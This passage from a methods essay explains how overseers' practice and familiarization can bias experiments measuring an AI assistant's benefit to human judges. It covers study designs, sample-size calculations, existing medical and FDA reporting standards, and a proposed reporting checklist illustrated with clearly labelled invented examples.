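Step 3 prevents the effects of ordinary task practice from being attributed to the assistant. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a human-AI classification experiment, participants with and without AI similarly did ten practice tasks, with feedback after each decision, and then 40 scored tasks. However, the researchers collected data from the group without AI in a separate batch, so a difference between the batches could affect the comparison.

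People who practice the same amount may still learn different amounts about the task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then practiced with or without AI help, and finally worked alone again. The rate of reward rose by 1.95 for those who practiced without AI and by 1.32 for those who had cheap AI help, though the evidence for a difference is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase, the two groups were about equally accurate, but those who had practiced with cheap help took 112 seconds, compared with 92 for those who had practiced without AI.

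### Separating task skill from skill with the assistant

The interaction shows how much practice changes the gain, but not why. Two more groups can help, both of which do the high level of practice. One practices alone and gets the assistant only for the test, while the other practices with the assistant and loses it for the test. Here are invented results for all six groups:

| Practice | Test | Accuracy |
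|---|---|---|
| Low | Unaided | 62% |
| Low | Aided | 64% |
| High, unaided | Unaided | 66% |
| High, aided | Aided | 78% |
| High, unaided | Aided | 70% |
| High, aided | Unaided | 63% |

The assistant adds 2 points with low practice and 12 with high practice, an interaction of 10 points. People who practiced alone gained 4 points when they first received the assistant, 2 more than the low-practice overseers, which accounts for 2 points of the interaction. The other 8 points, the difference between 78% and 70%, come from having practiced with the assistant rather than alone.

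Wang and Baiocchi call this 8-point difference the habituation effect. It can also be negative, for example if people start accepting everything the assistant suggests. If a new assistant makes people worse at first but practice reverses this, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a simpler interface or realistic training before people use it for real decisions. If the benefit shrinks with use, it may help to give refresher training or to offer assistance only on the cases where it is most useful.

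The last row in the table measures whether using the assistant makes people better or worse at working alone. In this example, people who used the assistant score 63% without it, three points below the 66% for people who practiced alone.

### Training to a criterion

Researchers can train each person until they reach a set standard, instead of giving everyone the same amount of practice. This suits a study of competent users, since some people need more practice than others. Cook describes a hernia surgery trial that required surgeons to have done ten keyhole repairs and then to show competence in five more under supervision.

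Accuracy is a poor criterion for ending training when a study aims to measure a gain in accuracy. If researchers train aided and unaided overseers until both groups get 75% of items right, they may eliminate the difference they want to measure. It makes more sense to test whether overseers can operate the assistant, for instance by having them use it to find the source behind a claim.

People can also pass short tests by luck. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone whose true accuracy is 60% has a 17% chance of passing. If they can try five times with new items, their chance of passing at least once rises to 60%, even if they learn nothing.

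Researchers could instead train each participant until they stop improving, but one person's scores are too noisy to show when that happens. At 70% accuracy, the difference between two 20-item blocks has a standard error of about 14 points. A better approach is to run a pilot study, see how much practice it takes for the group's average score to level off, and give everyone in the main study that amount.

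Speed isn't a reliable substitute for accuracy. In a cleft palate trial, *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* (2025), two surgeons new to the technique got faster over about 30 operations, but the rate of fistulas (holes in the repaired palate) stayed stable. An overseer might likewise get faster at using an assistant without making better judgments.

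### Practice on a different task

Researchers can also let people practice, with feedback, on a different task from the one in the test, as Khan and colleagues did with their debate judges. This design is useful for studying future systems whose answers nobody can check.

The disadvantage of practicing on a different task is that an assistant may fail in different places on different tasks. An overseer who has learned to distrust its arithmetic may be unprepared for court cases it invents. Researchers could randomly assign people to practice on either the test task or a different one, and compare how much each group improves. Unaided overseers should practice on the same tasks as the aided ones.

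### Repeated blocks and learning-curve models

Testing the same people in several blocks gives more detail than testing two levels of practice. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others receive it or lose it at different times. Researchers can then estimate the effects of first getting assistance, getting used to it and losing it, at several points in time. A study with five time points needs at least ten people, one for each schedule, and far more for precise estimates.

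A common alternative is to decide at random, item by item, whether to show the assistant's advice. This is efficient, but everyone gets only part of the experience that regular users would have. Suppose constant use would eventually add ten points to the gain because people learn when to trust the assistant. Under one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long study that shows advice on half of the items would underestimate the long-run gain by five points. In their simulations of this case, the more complicated design estimated the average gain more accurately only when the study had about 260 or more people. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behavior.

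Once researchers have results for individual items, they can fit a mixed-effects model, which accounts for the fact that answers from the same person tend to be alike. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct verdict = overseer + item + β₁ × aided + β₂ × log(trial) + β₃ × aided × log(trial).

The first two terms allow for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of items. "Aided" is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it, and "trial" is the number of items the person has done so far, including practice. β₁ is the assistant's effect on the first item, β₂ is how much people improve without it, and β₃ is how the assistant's effect changes with experience.

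The model uses the same learning rate for everyone. Researchers can let the rate vary from person to person, but this takes more data. The ROLARR team tried this, but their software could not fit the resulting model.

The shape of the curve is another assumption. A logarithmic curve never levels off, whereas the exponential curve used earlier does, so the two can give similar predictions over 100 items and very different ones at 1,000. Ramsay and colleagues tested several shapes on surgical data and found that none was clearly best. Predictions well beyond the amount of practice in a study are therefore unreliable.

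### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose each of the four groups has n people, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The main effect is the gain averaged over low and high practice. It compares 2n aided people with 2n unaided people, so its standard error is

√(10²/2n + 10²/2n) = 10/√n.

The interaction adds and subtracts four group averages, each based on only n people, so its standard error is twice as large:

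√(10²/n + 10²/n + 10²/n + 10²/n) = 20/√n.

Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For an effect of 5 points, n must therefore be at least (2.8 × 10/5)² = 31.4 for the main effect and (2.8 × 20/5)² = 125.4 for the interaction.

| Effect to detect | Standard error | People per group | Total |
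|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 points | 10/√n | 32 | 128 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 20/√n | 126 | 504 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 20/√n | 502 | 2,008 |

A team that recruited 128 people to measure the main effect would have a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. For a 2.5-point interaction, the chance would be 10%. Gelman also shows that statistically significant estimates at such low power are, on average, more than three times too large.

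The standard deviation of 10 points has to include chance variation in each person's score. On a 30-item test, the score of someone whose true accuracy is 70% has a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. If the standard deviation of true accuracy across people is itself 10 points, the study needs about 1.7 times as many people.

Testing everyone without the assistant beforehand can reduce the number of participants needed. If pretest scores correlate at 0.6 with main test scores, adjusting for them reduces the variance by 36%, and detecting the 5-point interaction requires 81 people per group instead of 126. But the pretest also gives everyone some task practice, so the low-practice groups are no longer complete beginners.

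### What a small team can do

A small team can give all participants about as much practice as the intended users will have, then compare an aided group with an unaided group. Detecting a 5-point gain this way takes about 63 people per group, or 126 in all. This design measures the gain at the intended users' level of familiarity, but it doesn't show how practice affects the gain.

To learn something about the effect of practice, the team can instead give an aided and an unaided group two blocks of items each and check whether the gap between the groups changes from the first block to the second. If scores in each block have a standard deviation of 10 points and a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, then with m people per group the change in the gap has a standard error of 14.1/√m. Detecting a 5-point change again takes about 63 people per group, a quarter of the total that the four-group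 experiment needs. With only 20 per group, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six points.

The team should randomize which items appear in which block, so that differences in item difficulty aren't mistaken for fatigue or learning. Even then, the gap between the aided and unaided groups could change because the aided group got more tired or lost interest in a new tool, rather than because they got better at using it with practice. The comparison also can't separate skill at the task from skill with the assistant, since the aided group practices both at once.

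Comparing blocks can also miss very fast learning, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. A one-hour session can't reveal habits that take weeks to form, so finding no change over 60 items doesn't show that the gain will stay the same for people who use the assistant every day.

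## What should a study report about familiarization?

Readers can't judge whether practice biased an oversight evaluation unless researchers report how much practice the overseers had and what it involved. The closest existing standards come from medicine, and several of them recommend that researchers describe how they trained users. Only one, US guidance on testing how safely people can operate medical devices, also recommends matching this training to what real users will get.

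### What existing standards cover

DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical studies in which AI advice affects real patients, covers familiarization most fully. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, list 27 items that they developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. The most relevant parts are:

- **3c:** the steps researchers took to familiarize users with the AI system, including any training before the study
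- **9b:** the users' characteristics at the start
- **10a:** users' exposure to the system and the number of times they used it
- **11:** any changes to the system during the study, with their timing, the reasons for them, and any change in outcomes afterwards
- **14b:** users' learning curves

Item 3c requires only a description, so a team could satisfy it by writing that users in the study watched a ten-minute video, even if real users would get a day's training. A team that has not measured a learning curve can satisfy item 14b by saying so and explaining why.

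The experts also discussed how users' trust changes with experience. Vasey and colleagues consider this essential for deciding when a comparative trial should start collecting data. They left trust out of the checklist because researchers have no commonly accepted way to measure it.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to an older, general checklist for randomized trials. The new items include the intended users (2a(i)), the version of the algorithm (5(i)), the expertise users need to handle the input data (5(iv)), and how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions (5(vi)). User training appears only in the explanations of 5(iv) and 5(vi), so researchers who work from the checklist alone could miss it.

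*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is newer but less useful for this purpose. Item 15d of its checklist covers the intended user and the expertise that user needs, but no item covers users' practice or training.

A paper could satisfy all 44 items in the current version of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) without explaining how the researchers prepared the clinicians who used the AI. The checklist's items on "training" concern the model. Item 16 recommends describing the instructions and training given to annotators, who label images to establish the correct answers.

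The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate advice for companies that test computer-aided detection software in reader studies. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), section IV.F, the agency recommends teaching readers how to use the device and take part in the study, and having them practice with the rating scale on normal and abnormal cases that will not appear in the test. It also recommends that companies send it a description of this training, along with the readers' qualifications and experience. The FDA doesn't recommend a number of practice cases or a way to choose cases that show the software's errors.

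When readers see the same cases in two sessions, the FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between them. Its list of possible biases includes memory of an earlier reading, but not practice with the device.

For software that clinicians consult only after reading an image themselves, the FDA accepts a design in which all clinicians read each case unaided first. They may report too few findings in this first reading, which would exaggerate the benefit of the software. To counter this, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases to remain unaided and telling the clinicians which ones only after the first reading.

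### Matching training to real use

The FDA's human factors guidance (2016) is stricter about training. Companies use human factors tests to check whether people can operate a device without serious errors. Under section 8.1.4, participants should get about the same training as real users, in content, format and delivery. If most users would get little or no training, participants should get none. The FDA considers a test invalid if participants' training differs from that of real users.

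Participants should also have time to forget some of what they learned. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but other cases call for a gap of one or more days. The test protocol should describe the training and the delay. Manufacturers typically shorten the delay because waiting for days or weeks is difficult, according to *Training Decay Selection for Usability Validation*.

Under section 8.1.2, companies should justify how many times participants use the device. People should get only one attempt with a defibrillator meant for the public, since further attempts would be irrelevant in a real emergency. A device that people use often and take time to master may call for several attempts, with results for each.

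A company can't dismiss errors in the test by promising "additional training" unless it has data showing that the training would work. By the same standard, oversight researchers who find a small gain would need evidence before claiming that more practice would increase it.

The FDA finalized related guidance in 2026 on what human factors information companies should submit. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) reports that one step is to ask whether a modified device comes with different training. A change in training can therefore be a reason to consider whether a device needs new human factors data. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples clarity in human factors guidance* reports that the guidance does not replace the FDA's advice on specific devices.

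| Standard | Description of users' training | Match with real training | Change with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Yes (3c) | No | Yes, or a reason for not measuring it (14b) |
| CONSORT-AI | Only in explanations (5(iv), 5(vi)) | No | No |
| STARD-AI | No | No | No |
| CLAIM, 2024 version | Only for annotators (16) | No | No |
| FDA, reader studies | Yes (IV.F) | No | No |
| FDA, human factors | Yes (8.1.4) | Yes (8.1.4) | For some devices (8.1.2) |

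Nobody wrote these standards for experiments with debate judges or online fact-checkers, though researchers running such experiments could borrow parts of them.

### A proposed checklist

The checklist below is an original proposal that combines parts of these standards with evidence about how practice affects measured gains. No standards body has endorsed it, and nobody has tested whether it improves reporting. Asterisks mark the minimum items for a short paper. The examples are invented and don't all describe the same study.

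| Item | Reason | Example of adequate wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier experience with the assistant and similar tools* | Overseers may arrive with skills and habits that the study did not give them. | "None of the 40 overseers had used this assistant. Thirty-one used a chatbot at least weekly." |
| 2. Minutes and items of practice in each arm* | Unequal practice can make skill at the task look like help from the assistant. | "Both groups practiced on the same 20 items. The median time was 31 minutes with the assistant and 24 without." |
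| 3. Instructions, including any stated accuracy | What overseers hear about the assistant can affect how carefully they check it. | "We told overseers that the assistant makes mistakes but gave no error rate. The appendix contains the full instructions." |
| 4. How researchers chose demonstrations and practice items, and the share showing errors | Overseers who have seen only successes may be slow to notice a failure. | "We drew 20 practice items at random. The assistant missed a flaw in three and raised a false objection in one." |
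| 5. Feedback during practice and testing* | Feedback can teach overseers when to doubt the assistant, but real overseers may never get any. | "Overseers saw the correct answer after each practice item but not during the test." |
| 6. Pass criteria and exclusions in each arm* | Removing weak overseers raises the average even if nobody learns anything. | "Both groups took the same quiz on the instructions. We excluded two of 41 aided overseers and one of 40 unaided overseers who failed it." |
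| 7. Delay before the test, and the version of the assistant | People forget, and an update can make what they learned out of date. | "Overseers took the test two to four days after practice. We used version 3.1 for both." |
| 8. Order of conditions* | Practice or fatigue from the first condition can affect the second. | "A random half worked unaided first. The gain was 9 points in this order and 4 in the other." |
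| 9. Gain in early and late blocks | A gain that is still changing may be a poor guide to long-term use. | "The gain was 3 points on the first 20 items and 7 on the last 20 (change: 4 points, 95% interval −2 to 10)." |
| 10. Intended overseers and their expected familiarity* | Readers need to know whom the result is about to judge whether the practice was suitable. | "Our results are for contract raters in their first week, who will get the same 20-minute tutorial." |
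| 11. Trial-level data | Other researchers can then estimate learning curves themselves. | "The dataset lists each overseer's answers in order, including practice, with the assistant's advice and the correct answer." |

A short paper could cover the six minimum items in about 65 words:

> Our results are for contract raters in their first week. None of our 80 overseers had used the assistant, and 52 used a chatbot weekly. Each overseer worked either with or without the assistant throughout. Both groups practiced on the same 20 items for about 25 minutes and saw the correct answers. They got no feedback during the test. We had no pass criterion and excluded nobody.

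The other five items can go in an appendix. If researchers publish the trial-level data, readers can calculate the early and late gains themselves. Researchers who did not record something should say so. Under a similar rule in CLAIM, researchers can mark an item "No" or "Not Applicable" and should explain why.

### One study with and without the checklist

In an invented study, overseers judge whether a chatbot's answers to tax questions are correct. Sixty people see an assistant's verdict on each answer and average 71% accuracy, while 72 people without the assistant average 63%. The paper reports a gain of eight points and mentions only that participants "received brief training".

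A reader with only this information would probably expect a gain of about eight points for both temporary workers and permanent staff, but the completed checklist would change that expectation.

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Earlier experience | Nobody had used the assistant; about two thirds of each group used a chatbot weekly |
| 2. Practice | Aided: 25 minutes, including 10 items. Unaided: 5 minutes of instructions and no items |
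| 3. Instructions | Aided overseers heard that the assistant was "about 90% accurate"; it was right on 80% of the test items |
| 4. Demonstrations | Researchers picked three, all with correct verdicts; the assistant was wrong on one of 10 randomly drawn practice items |
| 5. Feedback | Correct answers after each practice item; none during the test |
| 6. Pass criteria | Aided overseers had to get 7 of 10 practice items right. Twelve of 72 failed. They took the test anyway and averaged 59%, but the main result leaves them out. Unaided overseers had no criterion |
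| 7. Delay and version | No delay; same version throughout |
| 8. Order | Separate groups, assigned at random |
| 9. Early and late gain | First 20 items: 4 points (67% against 63%). Last 20 items: 12 points (75% against 63%) |
| 10. Intended overseers | Permanent staff who will use the assistant every day and rarely find out whether they were right |
| 11. Trial-level data | Public, with answers in order and the assistant's verdicts |

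The exclusions account for two of the eight points. If the 12 people who failed are put back, the aided group averages

(60 × 71 + 12 × 59) / 72 = 69%,

and the gain is six points.

Some of those six points may come from practice at the task, since only the aided group saw ten tax questions with their correct answers. If practice added two points, the assistant added only four. Readers can't tell from the checklist how large the practice effect was, but without the checklist they would have had no reason to suspect one.

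The early and late results suggest that experienced users might benefit more from the assistant. The gain rose by eight points from the first half of the test to the second, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13, counting only chance variation in people's answers. The aided group's head start at the task probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have mattered most at the beginning. Aided overseers were probably still learning to use the assistant, although the unaided group might also have tired more quickly.

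If the four points of deductions apply equally to both halves, an organization that hires people for a single short session might expect almost no gain on the first 20 items, while one with permanent staff might expect eight points or more. The published figure of eight points would be a good guide only for the second organization.

The instructions are another reason for caution. Overseers heard that the assistant was more accurate than it was, and all three demonstrations showed it succeeding. The trial-level data would show whether they trusted it too readily. If the 60 overseers in the main result accepted 80% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, their accuracy would be

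0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 71%,

which matches the result. If more accurate instructions reduced their acceptance of wrong verdicts to 45% and changed nothing else, they would score 75%.

### Do researchers follow checklists?

Researchers often leave out what reporting guidelines recommend. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items, such as the main results, but only 30.3% of the items specific to AI. None reported how users became familiar with the system (item 3c), how much they used it (item 10a) or their learning curves (item 14b).

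This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. Nine of the 19 studies came out before the month DECIDE-AI appeared, and none cited it. The reviewers also took patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation. Some included studies compared machine-learning methods, so they may have had no users to train.

Adherence to CLAIM varies too. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* examined 138 papers on brain tumors from 2018 to 2021, when the checklist was new or did not yet exist. The papers met an average of 20 of its 42 items, or 48%. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, which covers a disease around dental implants, found average adherence of 73.3%, but none of the studies it reviewed provided a registration or an accessible protocol. The two averages come from different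 fields and reviewers, so they aren't evidence that reporting improved.

The evidence that guidelines improve reporting is better for older guidelines. Reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies became more complete in the years after STARD, the predecessor of STARD-AI, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. Vasey and colleagues also cite evidence that guidelines such as CONSORT improve reporting. Other changes, such as stricter journals, could explain part of any improvement over time.

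Researchers can more easily ignore a long checklist. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. Researchers also have many guidelines to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* covers 16 publications in that field alone. Asking for six items is more realistic than asking for eleven, especially if journals and conferences require them at submission. Journal editors who helped develop CONSORT-AI reported that submitted papers often lacked important details about the AI intervention.

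Reporting every item doesn't make a study good, and Vasey and colleagues give the same warning about DECIDE-AI. The invented tax study answers all eleven items, but it gave practice items to only one group and excluded weak overseers from only that group.

### Could a checklist make studies less realistic?

Researchers might design overseers' practice to look good on a checklist rather than to resemble real use. For example, they might give every overseer 20 practice items with a fixed share of errors, even though real overseers will watch a two-minute video and start work. Results would be easier to compare across studies, but they would describe a level of familiarity that few real overseers have.

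The proposed checklist therefore does not require a set amount of practice. A team that gives no practice can satisfy it by reporting that and stating who the intended overseers are. This is consistent with the FDA's human factors guidance, under which participants should receive no training if real users would receive none.

Giving both groups equal practice can also be unrealistic. An organization that introduces an assistant may train only the staff who get it. A study that copies this arrangement measures the combined effect of the assistant and the training, which may be what the organization wants to know. The result is misleading if the researchers attribute the whole difference to the assistant, because another organization might then skip the training and expect the same gain.

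Researchers who want results that are both realistic and comparable across studies can adapt the four-group experiment. One level of practice is the preparation that real overseers get, and the other is a standard introduction that other teams also use. Measuring the gain at both levels takes twice as many people as measuring it at one level with the same precision. A team that can't recruit that many should keep the realistic level and report what the preparation involved.
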